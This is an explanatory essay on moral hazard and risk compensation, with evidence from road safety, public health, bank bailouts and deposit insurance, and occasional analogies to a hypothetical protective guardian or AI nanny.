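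Even when people readily take more risks because they are protected, they can still end up much safer. Spectators and pit crews, like Peltzman's pedestrians, are exposed to the extra crashes without the protection of a restraint.

Ordinary cyclists gain less from going faster, and helmets do not appear to make them reckless. Most of the studies that Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019) gave no support to risk compensation, and in many of them helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists. However, careful people are more likely to wear helmets, so these comparisons could hide a small effect. Researchers have asked the same question about children in safety gear, whose parents also decide how much risk to allow.

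### Overdoses, HIV and vaccines

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time, which makes it one of the closest things to a rescuer. Doleac and Mukherjee, in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), compared American cities before and after states made the drug easier to obtain. Opioid-related emergency visits and thefts increased, and deaths did not fall overall. They interpreted this as moral hazard, in which people use more opioids or stronger ones because an overdose is less likely to kill them.

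The emergency visits are ambiguous, because a person revived with naloxone may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died. The laws also spread at about the same time as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and passing a law does not by itself get the drug to people. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019), in *Association Between State Laws Facilitating Pharmacy Distribution of Naloxone and Risk of Fatal Overdose*, separated the laws by type. They found that deaths fell substantially where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, while weaker laws had no clear effect. Tse and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed studies of people who had received naloxone and found no good evidence that they used more drugs.

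A large moral hazard effect from naloxone would be surprising. The drug puts dependent users into withdrawal, which is very unpleasant, and someone else has to be present to give it. Like insured patients, people who use opioids still have good reasons to avoid needing rescue.

People change their behaviour when they take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that prevents infection with HIV. Traeger and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection on Sexual Risk Behavior in Men Who Have Sex With Men*, reviewed studies in which participants knew they were taking the real drug. Most of these studies found more sex without condoms, and some sexually transmitted infections became more common. Testing for risk compensation requires that participants know they are taking the drug, because in a placebo trial nobody knows who is protected, so the drug cannot make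 its users feel safer than the comparison group.

The English PROUD trial avoided this problem by giving some gay men the drug immediately and others a year later, and everyone knew which group he was in. Those who got it immediately caught far less HIV, and other infections were about as common in both groups. Even users who doubled their exposure would keep most of this benefit, as would people who doubled their risks because they knew a guardian would prevent nine in ten deaths. Unlike condoms, however, PrEP does not protect against syphilis or gonorrhoea. Risk compensation therefore mainly increases harms that the protection does not cover, just as safer cars may endanger pedestrians. A guardian that prevented only serious harm could similarly increase the number of minor injuries.

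Vaccines have produced less risk compensation than critics feared. Some parents worried that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would encourage them to have sex. Bednarczyk and colleagues (2012), in *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds*, checked medical records for pregnancies, infections and advice about contraception, and found no significant difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated girls. Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, followed British adults through the Covid-19 vaccine campaign and found little sign that vaccination made them follow the rules less closely.

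### When people compensate

The offsets below are rough. They measure different outcomes, so a figure for crashes is not directly comparable with one for deaths.

| Protection | What happened | Approximate offset |
|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules (Peltzman) | Fewer occupant deaths, more pedestrian deaths | 100% |
| US car safety rules (Crandall and Graham) | Some extra deaths outside cars | Well below 100% |
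| US seat-belt laws (Cohen and Einav) | No significant effect of belt use outside cars | None detected; about 20% on the least favourable result |
| Faster acceleration at a junction (Science Serving Society) | Drivers accepted shorter gaps | 74% of the safety margin |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*) | Faster, sharper driving; no fewer crashes | About 100% of crashes, less of the harm |
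| NASCAR head restraints (Pope and Tollison) | More crashes, very few serious driver injuries | Small for drivers; bystanders worse off |
| Bicycle helmets | Mostly no riskier riding | Little or none |
| Naloxone | Studies disagree about deaths | Disputed, probably small |
| HIV prophylaxis | Less condom use, much less HIV | Small for HIV; other infections may rise |
| HPV and Covid vaccines | Little change in behaviour | Little or none |

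Vrolix summarises a framework by Hedlund for explaining why people compensate for some safety measures and not others. Hedlund argued that people compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to take more risk, and they are free to do so.

Few drivers know that their car doors contain side-impact beams, so the beams can hardly make them careless. Racing drivers notice their restraints, win races by taking risks and choose their own speed, and they compensate a great deal. An eleven-year-old who has had the HPV vaccine may not know what it is for. Compensation also depends on whether people can respond. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggests that some experiments found no compensation because the participants could not undo the change in risk. When a simulator let drivers undo it, they overcompensated on some specific behaviours.

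People may also misjudge how well they are protected. The Science Serving Society chapter describes a five-year American study in which cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones, after allowing for the number of people crossing. Pedestrians apparently felt safer inside the lines, while drivers took no more care. The offset exceeded 100% because the lines gave pedestrians little real protection.

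Elvik adds that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that reduce the harm accidents cause. This seems to contradict the care model, in which a sprinkler and an insurance policy weaken the reward for care equally. Lund and O'Neill suggested that feedback explains the difference. Drivers feel better brakes at every junction and soon learn how late they can brake, but they don't notice an airbag until a crash. A guardian that stepped in only during rare disasters would be more like the airbag, even if everyone knew it existed. One that stepped in at every small mistake would show people, many times a day, how careless they could be without getting hurt.

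## Bank rescues

If moral hazard is large anywhere, it should be large in banks that expect a rescue, because a bank's owners can lose only the money they put in. Drivers and patients who trust their protection can still lose their lives or their health if they are careless.

### How an expected rescue changes a bank's choices

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. Suppose a bank's owners put in $10 million, creditors lend it another $90 million, and it lends out the whole $100 million for a year. To keep the sums simple, assume the creditors only want to get $90 million back on average. Safe loans always bring in $104 million. Risky loans bring in $110 million nine times out of ten and $40 million otherwise, an average of $103 million.

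If nobody will rescue the bank, creditors who see it making risky loans know that they may get only $40 million. To make up for this, they ask for $95.6 million when things go well. If they expect the government to repay them in full, they stop asking for this premium:

| | Creditors ask for | Owners end up with, on average | Taxpayers pay, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $90 million | $14 million | nothing |
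| Risky loans, no rescue expected | $95.6 million | $13 million | nothing |
| Risky loans, rescue expected | $90 million | $18 million | $5 million |

The premium makes risky loans a bad choice for the owners. Without it, they gain $4 million by switching to them, while taxpayers lose $5 million. The expected rescue makes borrowing so cheap that the owners gain even though the government lets them lose their whole investment when the loans go bad. In this example, even a 20% chance of a rescue is enough to make the risky loans more profitable.

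Forssbaeck and Nielsen (2016), in *TARP and Market Discipline*, tested whether creditors behave this way. They studied the subordinated debt of 123 US banking groups from 2004 to 2013. If a bank fails, holders of this debt are repaid only after other creditors. When a bank's risk of distress rose by one standard deviation, the bank paid about 0.6 percentage points more interest on this debt. But creditors reacted half as strongly to risk when a bailout was one standard deviation more likely than average. The largest banks seem to account for this weaker reaction, and it did not last.

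### German banks that could count on help

It is harder to show that the banks themselves respond to protection. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a study of 781 banks in 90 countries, found that banks with a better chance of government support borrowed more and held riskier assets. But rescuers help banks in trouble, so protected banks may look risky even if protection does not make them take more risk.

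Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, avoided this problem by using records of 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, 8% of the banks were in distress, meaning they would not have survived without support. About three quarters of these received new capital, and the rest had to merge with another bank. The capital came from insurance funds that the banking associations ran, not from taxpayers.

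Dam and Koetter used regional politics as a factor that changed a bank's chance of rescue without directly changing how much risk it took. Local politicians often sit on the boards of German banks and have influence over the associations. Distressed banks were less likely to get capital around a state election, apparently because voters dislike bailouts. They were more likely to get it under a conservative state government with a comfortable lead over the opposition. Dam and Koetter used these patterns, along with differences between regional regulators, to estimate the chance of rescue for every bank, including healthy ones, and then checked whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often.

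The published version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) reports that a rise of two standard deviations in bailout expectations increased a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In the working paper, a rise of that size increased a bank's chance of rescue from about 38% to 89%.

The method would fail if politics also affected risk directly, for example if politicians pressed savings banks, which local governments own, to lend more before elections. But the effect remained when Dam and Koetter left out the savings banks, and it came mainly from cooperative banks, which belong to their members. More recently, S&P Global Ratings (2026) reports that several local cooperative banks made riskier investments than expected and that some needed money from the sector's protection fund. This does not show that the fund made them careless.

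Distress became over 40% more common, but this offset only about a tenth of the benefit of likelier rescue. With a 38% chance of rescue and 6.6% of banks in distress, about 4.1% of banks a year would be in distress and get no help. With an 89% chance and 9.4% in distress, only 1.0% would. If banks had not changed their behaviour, the figure would have been 0.7%. Moral hazard mostly added to the rescuers' costs, since they had to save 8.4% of banks a year instead of 5.9%. A guardian that could rescue people with almost no expense or effort would have less reason to worry about this.

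### Fines and warnings

German supervisors also had ways to punish banks without letting them fail. In the 2011 paper, Dam and Koetter found that moral hazard was weaker where supervisors had acted against a bank's managers, for instance by limiting their powers or refusing to let someone become a branch director. These measures cut the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points. Fines cut it by about 0.45 points, though for many banks this effect was not statistically significant. Warnings, which supervisors used more often, did not reduce moral hazard. When Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, the effect of fines was more robust than that of measures against managers.

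The measures that worked left the rescue in place, as did the $41 charge for leaving the stove. They also depend on continued supervision. Levine (2026) warned that cuts to US bank supervision, including plans to reduce staff by about 30%, could weaken the limits on excessive risk-taking.

### Having more to lose

An expected rescue can also make a bank more careful. If the bank is likely to survive, its owners can expect more years of profit, so they have more to lose by ruining it. Economists call this the value effect. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, working paper 1999, journal article 2003) showed that the value effect can outweigh moral hazard. For this to happen, the central bank has to commit in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy.

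An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a bank earns its owners $10 million a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that a recession destroys it. It will last ten years on average, so it is worth $100 million (ignoring interest). The owners can take a gamble that earns an extra $15 million now but has a 10% chance of ruining the bank. On average, the gamble costs them $10 million in future profits, so they take it.

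Now suppose the government promises to save the bank from half of the recessions that would destroy it. The bank will then last 20 years on average and be worth $200 million. The same gamble now costs the owners $20 million, so they turn it down.

If the government instead prevents half of all failures, whatever their cause, the bank is again worth $200 million. But the gamble now has only a 5% chance of ruining the bank, so it costs the owners $10 million, as it did at the start, and they take it.

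Protection therefore encourages caution when it covers misfortunes that people cannot influence but not the results of their own choices. The owners also have to believe that the protector will save their bank from such misfortunes and will refuse to save it if its own bad loans ruin it, and that refusal raises the Samaritan's dilemma again.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, argue that rescues can make banks more prudent by stopping contagion, the spread of failure from one bank to another. A bank gains little from being careful if other banks' failures may bring it down anyway. Rescues are more likely to encourage prudence if the danger of contagion is high and owners profit little from being bailed out.

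By the same reasoning, a guardian that stopped asteroids but left people to bear the consequences of their own mistakes would give them more reason to be careful, because they would have a safer future to lose. A hidden guardian would not have this effect, because people would not know that their future was safer.

### Germany ends its guarantees

Germany provided a natural experiment on both effects. German governments used to guarantee the debts of two kinds of public bank. Savings banks are mostly small local lenders that rely on deposits. The Landesbanken are large regional banks that raise much of their money on bond markets and are owned by the federal states and the savings banks. After private banks complained that the guarantees were an unfair subsidy, Germany and the European Commission agreed in July 2001 to end them. Because no banking crisis prompted the agreement, the effect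 of losing the guarantee is easier to separate from the effect of being in trouble.

If the guarantees had mainly caused moral hazard, the banks should have become more careful without them. If the value effect had been stronger, they should have become less careful, because more expensive borrowing would reduce their future profits.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, used records of savings banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006 and found that the banks became more careful after the agreement to end their guarantee. The banks cut off their riskiest borrowers, and the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17.2%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer. Risk fell more at savings banks that had been riskier before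 and so had gained more from the guarantee. A control group of German banks that had never had the guarantee showed no such changes.

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that savings banks took more risk after the same event. They agree that borrowing became more expensive for these banks, but they attribute the increase to the Landesbanken rather than to closer monitoring by creditors. The Landesbanken faced higher borrowing costs when they lost their own guarantees, and these costs spread to the savings banks through the public banking network. The higher costs made the savings banks less valuable, so they had less to lose by taking risks.

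Both accounts have some support. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, note that the German government's economic advisers expected little direct effect on savings banks, because deposit insurance already covered most of their funding. That supports Körner and Schnabel's doubts about closer monitoring. But Gropp and colleagues found that interest rates on savings banks' own bonds rose as soon as the decision became public, and they provide detailed evidence on which borrowers lost credit.

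The results may be compatible. Gropp and colleagues compared savings banks with other banks, while Körner and Schnabel, in their work on funding costs, compared savings banks whose Landesbanks' credit ratings fell by different amounts. Savings banks as a group could have become more careful even if those whose Landesbank was downgraded most became less careful.

The Landesbanken took more risk. Fischer and colleagues found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies than other banks did, and charged them lower interest rates. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected to lose most from the end of the guarantee. By 2006, seven Landesbanken also sponsored 8.4% of the world's asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by assets such as mortgages. DBRS Morningstar (2024) describes past risk-taking by Landesbanken as outsized and very costly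 to taxpayers and savings banks.

Timing helps explain this, because the agreement let public banks go on issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. The Landesbanken knew at once that their future profits would be smaller, but for four years their creditors still had no reason to charge them for risk. During those years the banks issued large amounts of cheap guaranteed bonds. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they end guarantees. A guardian that planned to leave, as Goertzel's AI nanny would, could face a similar rush to take risks while its protection lasted.

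### The American rescue of 2008

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US government set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Its largest part put about $205 billion into 707 banks. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks whose applications the government approved with similar banks it rejected.

The approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they made riskier loans. Compared with the rejected banks, they became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. They also bought riskier securities, and their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. Yet they looked safer by official measures, because the new money had raised their ratio of capital to assets by 13.6%. The banks had swapped safer assets for riskier ones of the same general type, which regulators' ratios did not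 detect.

Some banks won approval for the money but never took it. Duchin and Sosyura found that these banks increased their risk by an amount similar to that of the banks that took it, so neither the cash nor the rules attached to it can be the main explanation. All the approved banks had a sign that the government would probably support them again. This is unusually direct evidence that knowing about protection can change behaviour even when no help arrives.

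Approval was not random, however, and the government may have picked banks whose risk was about to rise anyway. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura used banks' local connections to politicians on the finance committees of the House of Representatives, much as Dam and Koetter had used state politics, and got similar results. Eufinger, Gorostiaga and Richter (2023) also used political connections in *Concentrating on Bailouts* and found that US banks with a better chance of a bailout held less diversified portfolios.

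Creditors have become less sure of a rescue since the crisis. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimated bailout expectations for the largest US banks from their share and debt prices. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the market-implied chance that the government would not rescue such a bank rose from about 5% before the crisis to around 10% afterwards, and eventually to as much as 20%. New laws that make it easier to impose losses on creditors may be one reason.

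These banks now pay roughly 170% more to borrow on wholesale markets, after allowing for their risk of insolvency. The estimated chance of rescue is still about 87% on average, but creditors lose money only if no rescue comes. The chance of that has risen by 160%, from 5% to 13%, which is why borrowing costs rose so much. The higher cost gives banks a reason to be careful, though it does not prove that they have been.

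### Why banks take the same risks

Duchin and Sosyura also found that the approved banks mainly added assets that would do badly if the whole economy did badly. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, offer a reason banks might choose risks that could make them fail together.

In their model, banks can borrow for short periods to make long-term investments. This lets them grow, but they get into trouble if they cannot renew their loans in a crisis. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects the whole economy. It helps fund some worthless projects and encourages banks to take the same risks again. Much of this harm is the same however many banks need help, so the central bank will accept it only when many do.

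Suppose a rate cut that would rescue failing banks costs the economy $30 billion, and each bank failure costs it $5 billion. The central bank does better to cut rates if ten banks are about to fail, but not if only three are. A bank can therefore expect a rescue if it takes the same risk as nine others, but not if it takes that risk alone. The risk becomes safer for each bank as more banks take it, and a bank that stays cautious earns less.

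In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks make their risks as similar as they can, whereas standard investment theory predicts that a firm will try to do well when others do badly. Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt, starting with the banks that governments are most tempted to save. Breaking up large banks would not help, because many small banks can fail together too.

Neyman's night watchman would also leave small harms alone and act only against large ones, so governments might feel safer taking a risk that threatened the whole world than one that threatened only their own country. But banks gain from failing together because the central bank's tools are blunt and expensive. If a guardian could save one country as easily as a hundred, governments would not have this reason to prefer shared risks.

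## Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay savers if their bank fails, usually up to a limit. Unlike a bailout, which is uncertain until it happens, the promise is written into law. It can save a sound bank from a panic, but it also makes risk-taking more attractive to the bank's owners.

### How a sound bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that fails even though its investments are sound. The example below follows the paper's reasoning with invented numbers.

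Suppose 100 savers have $100 each. They can invest in projects that double their money after two years but return only the original sum if stopped after one. Twenty-five of the savers will need their money after a year, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. A saver who invests alone will get $100 if she needs the money early and $200 if she doesn't.

A bank can make this bad luck less painful. It pools the savings, pays $120 to anyone who withdraws after a year, and divides what is left among those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the others get $187 each. Cautious savers would prefer this to investing alone, but the bank has now promised more than it could pay if everyone came at once:

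| Savers who withdraw after a year | Each of them gets | Each saver who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $120 | $187 |
| 50 | $120 | $160 |
| 70 | $120 | $107 |
| 99 | $120 for the first 83, little or nothing for the rest | nothing |

A saver who doesn't need her money early should wait if she expects few people to withdraw. If she expects 67 or more of the others to withdraw, she should too, even if she knows the bank's projects are excellent. Either expectation comes true if all the savers share it. Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could therefore start a run if people believed that others would react to it, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, or sunspots.

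In a full run, the bank has to stop all its projects and savers get only $100 on average, so they would have done better without a bank.

The bank could protect itself by refusing further withdrawals once 25 people have been paid. Savers who can wait would then know that enough money would be left for them, so they would have no reason to run. But if 35 people turned out to need their money, ten of them would be unable to withdraw it.

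A government guarantee avoids this problem. Suppose the government promises $187 to everyone who waits, whatever the others do. Waiting is then always better than taking $120, so only the savers who need their money early withdraw it. The bank can pay everyone itself, and the guarantee costs the government nothing. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the government has to collect some tax if the number of people who need money early is unpredictable, but the guarantee still prevents runs.

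This works only if savers know about the guarantee. If the government kept it secret, all 100 would still run. The bank would owe $12,000 and could raise only $10,000, so the government would have to pay the other $2,000. The economy would also lose the $7,000 that the projects would have earned for the savers who could have waited.

A hidden guardian would have the same difficulty with any harm people cause out of fear of each other. For example, two countries that both want peace may still go to war if each expects the other to strike first. A known guardian that promised to stop any invasion would remove this reason to attack, and might never have to stop one.

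### Why the owners may gamble

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, banks can invest only in safe projects. They acknowledged that if managers could secretly choose riskier ones, insurance would create moral hazard, and they expected that governments would need to regulate insured banks.

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to put a price on this problem by treating the guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it is worth less. In effect, the owners of an insured bank can hand its assets to the insurer, which then pays off the depositors. This right is worth nothing while the assets exceed the deposits, and becomes more valuable the further the assets fall below the deposits. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* notes that researchers now routinely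 use option formulas to price deposit insurance.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 95. It can keep the assets safe, or take a gamble that leaves it with either 120 or 70, with equal chance:

| | Assets | Owners get | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds | 120 | 25 | 0 |
| Gamble fails | 70 | 0 | 25 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

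On average, the gamble loses 5 overall, but the owners gain 7.5 because the insurer loses 12.5. Without insurance, depositors who expected the gamble would demand higher interest, as creditors do when they expect no rescue, and the owners would choose the safe option.

A riskier gamble is even better for the owners. If the assets could end up at 140 or 50, their average value would still be 95, but the owners' expected payoff would be 22.5. Merton's option likewise gains value as the future value of the bank's assets becomes more uncertain.

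The temptation to gamble is strongest at a bank that is already insolvent. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors 95 but its assets are worth only 90. Closing it now would leave the owners with nothing and cost the insurer 5. If the owners instead take a gamble that is equally likely to leave the assets worth 110 or 50, the assets lose 10 on average. The owners' expected payoff nevertheless rises to 7.5, while the insurer's expected loss rises to 22.5.

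Many American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, were in this position in the early 1980s. Interest rates had risen sharply, so the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. Insured depositors had little reason to leave, and regulators let many insolvent associations stay open. Lawmakers also gave them more freedom to make risky investments, and some bet heavily on commercial property. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Moral hazard didn't cause all of this loss, since higher interest rates had ruined many associations before they began to gamble.

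### American states before federal insurance

Some of the best evidence on deposit insurance comes from eight American states that passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. State-chartered banks could join the insurance schemes, but national banks, which held federal charters, could not, even in the same town. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this difference to study banks from 1900 to 1920. They compared insured banks with national banks in the same state, and with both kinds of bank in neighbouring states that had no insurance.

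Researchers found that deposit insurance increased an insured bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%. As a share of assets, the bank's cash fell by 3.5 percentage points and its capital, the owners' stake, fell by 2.6 points. The bank therefore had less money in reserve for its size and was less able to absorb losses.

Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the laws did not take effect until 1911 and 1916, respectively. Deposits at their state banks did not jump until the insurance was in force, which suggests that the growth was not just a result of states passing the laws when their banks were about to expand anyway.

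Calomiris and Jaremski also found that uninsured state banks lost deposits if they had little capital, lent out a large share of their assets, or owned a lot of property, usually from failed loans. At insured banks, these warning signs had almost no effect on deposits. Savers had apparently stopped checking whether their bank was safe, so a careless bank could grow as easily as a careful one.

Insured banks took the most extra risk where they had the best opportunity. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War, and insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops were rising in price. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance systems collapsed. The protection was much weaker than depositors had thought. The states had not promised to cover the funds' debts, so depositors lost money in every state except Texas.

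An earlier study by Aldunate also found that insured banks attracted deposits, but it found no effect on risk or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski's result is more convincing because they covered more banks and a longer period. The boom, however, makes it harder to say how much insurance would increase risk in ordinary times. When Calomiris and Jaremski left out the war years, the effect on capital was almost as large, but the effect on cash nearly disappeared.

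### More risk in good years, less in a crisis

Comparisons between countries also suggest that deposit insurance makes banking less stable, but they are harder to interpret. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises. The association was stronger where insurance covered more of people's savings, where banks could set their own interest rates, and where institutions were weak. But governments may adopt insurance because they already expect banking problems, which would make insurance look more harmful than it is.

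*The Spread of Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and Chen, 2018) addressed this by using international influences on countries' decisions to adopt or expand insurance, and found that more generous insurance led banks to hold riskier assets, including more mortgages. However, *Deposit Insurance and Banking Sector Stability* (Kgari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 54 African countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that wider coverage made banks more stable. This is surprising if weak institutions make deposit insurance more dangerous, because many of these countries have weaker institutions than the richer countries in earlier studies.

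One reason for the disagreement may be that the benefit appears mainly in a panic. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2012) studied 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries before and during the global financial crisis in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* They classified countries by their deposit insurance in 2003, so that guarantees introduced during the crisis would not distort the comparison. Their main measure of safety was how far a bank's returns would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital.

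From 2004 to 2006, this safety measure was about 38% lower in countries with deposit insurance than in countries without it, after allowing for other differences. From 2007 to 2009, it was about 25% higher. Anginer and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the benefit overall, but their calculation weights risky years before and during the crisis equally. A bank failure during a crisis can do much more damage, because other banks are fragile too.

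The study's classification is also unusual. A country counted as insured only if it had fully repaid depositors the last time a bank failed, so a country with deposit insurance but a strict coverage limit could count as uninsured. The study is therefore better evidence about generous protection than about deposit insurance in general.

*Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk-taking* (2013) reports that banks' capital ratios fell by about 15% after countries introduced deposit insurance, but that large, systemically important banks did not respond. These banks may already have believed that the government would not let them fail.

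### Silicon Valley Bank and the American limit

The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933 and created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to run it. The first limit was $2,500 per depositor, or about $46,000 in 2016 dollars (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2017). The limit is now $250,000, which covers most households but not the accounts that many companies use to pay their staff.

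The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, showed how dangerous this gap could be. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and in March 2023 its customers learned that it had sold some of them at a loss. They withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Two days later, the government announced that it would protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the limit, but not its shareholders.

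Unlike the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, Silicon Valley Bank had made a bad investment. But the run forced it to take its losses at once, when it might otherwise have had years to recover. The government's promise came too late to prevent the run, because customers did not know they would be protected when they withdrew their money. The promise may have prevented runs at other banks while giving large depositors a reason to expect the same treatment next time.

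The failure renewed bipartisan interest in deposit insurance reform, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*. On 25 March 2026, members of Congress announced four bills on the subject, as ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026) reports. One of them, the Main Street Depositor Protection Act, would raise the limit for accounts that pay no interest, which businesses often use for payroll. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, says that the FDIC would set the new limit between $250,000 and $5 million for these accounts at eligible banks. Earlier versions proposed $20 million and then $10 million.

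In September 2026, when the general limit was still $250,000, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) reported that a group of community banks planned to offer private insurance above it. Sceptics pointed to the poor record of earlier private schemes. Diamond and Dybvig's model suggests that such schemes are difficult because a private insurer needs enough reserves to make its promise believable, whereas a government can raise taxes. In 2016 the FDIC guaranteed about $7 trillion of deposits with a fund of $75 billion, and savers still trusted it.

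Congress has also made it easier to work around the limit. In a reciprocal deposit arrangement, banks exchange parts of their customers' large deposits so that each part is small enough to be insured. A town with $1 million could spread its money over four banks while dealing with only one of them. *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that a housing bill would give small banks more room to attract large depositors this way. The provision was law by 20 July, according to *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* (Ludwig, 2026).

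Whether to raise the limit depends partly on how well large depositors monitor their banks. Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance would be better than limited cover. The early state schemes suggest that complete insurance could remove a useful check, since uninsured savers moved their money away from risky banks. But at Silicon Valley Bank, uninsured companies left large sums in place while the risk built up, then all tried to withdraw their money at the same time. If large depositors usually behave like this, insuring them would prevent runs with little loss of useful monitoring.

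### Making the gamble less attractive

Governments can keep the guarantee and still make gambling less profitable, for example by requiring the owners to put in more of their own money. Suppose the bank in the earlier example still has assets of 100 but owes depositors only 75. The owners get 25 if they choose safety and an average of 22.5 if they gamble, so they choose safety. They would do the same with any stake above 20.

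The capital requirement has to be strict enough, however. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insured state banks kept their capital close to the legal minimum, which was often too low to prevent insolvency. Losses also use up capital, so a bank that was once safe may begin to gamble after a bad year unless supervisors close it or make its owners put in more money.

Good supervision seems to make a large difference. Anginer and colleagues compared countries whose supervisors had more or less power, for example to replace a bank's managers. Where supervisors were powerful, full insurance was not associated with a significant increase in the risk that banks posed to the financial system before the crisis, and was associated with lower risk during it. Where supervisors were weak, full insurance was associated with higher risk in both periods. Few of the banks they studied were in countries with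 full insurance, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) had already warned governments to address weaknesses in their supervision before adopting deposit insurance.

An insurer can also charge risky banks more. A flat premium does not discourage risk-taking, and it makes careful banks subsidise careless ones. In Kansas, where banks could choose whether to join the state scheme, at least 35% stayed out. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insurance led to smaller increases in lending and smaller reductions in cash there than in states where membership was compulsory.

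*FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDIC proposed large cuts to its premiums because its insurance fund was in good health. Lower premiums need not encourage gambling if risky banks still pay enough extra. In the example with deposits of 95, the owners gain 7.5 by gambling, so any surcharge above 7.5 would make them choose safety, provided the insurer noticed the gamble in time to charge for it.

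## Leaving people unsure whether rescue will come

Savers with insured deposits know in advance what they will get if their bank fails. Central banks have usually been vaguer about the help they give to banks themselves. A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a bank that cannot borrow elsewhere. The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in 1873 that central banks should announce their policy on such loans beforehand, but many central bankers have preferred to leave banks unsure of rescue, hoping that this will keep the banks careful.

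E. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued for "constructive ambiguity" in testimony to a US Senate committee in May 1990. According to Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*, which quotes the testimony, he wanted the authorities to stay vague about what they would do for a troubled bank, and how and when they would do it. He accepted that financial markets dislike uncertainty and said that this was "just the point".

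The careless cook shows how the policy is meant to work. The cook stays by the stove if insurance covers less than a third of the damage, or if the chance that someone else will pay for the whole fire seems to be less than one in three. In the second case, the cook's care depends only on what the cook believes the chance to be. If cooks believed that the protector paid for one fire in four, and it actually paid for them all, they would be both careful and fully covered. *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending* (Goodfriend and Lacker, 1999) describes constructive ambiguity in much this way, as an attempt to make rescue seem less likely while keeping the option of carrying one out.

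### Why people see through the vagueness

A protector may want people to expect no help, but still want to rescue them after a disaster, because refusing at that point can no longer prevent it. Economists call this time inconsistency because the best policy to announce beforehand is not the best one to carry out later.

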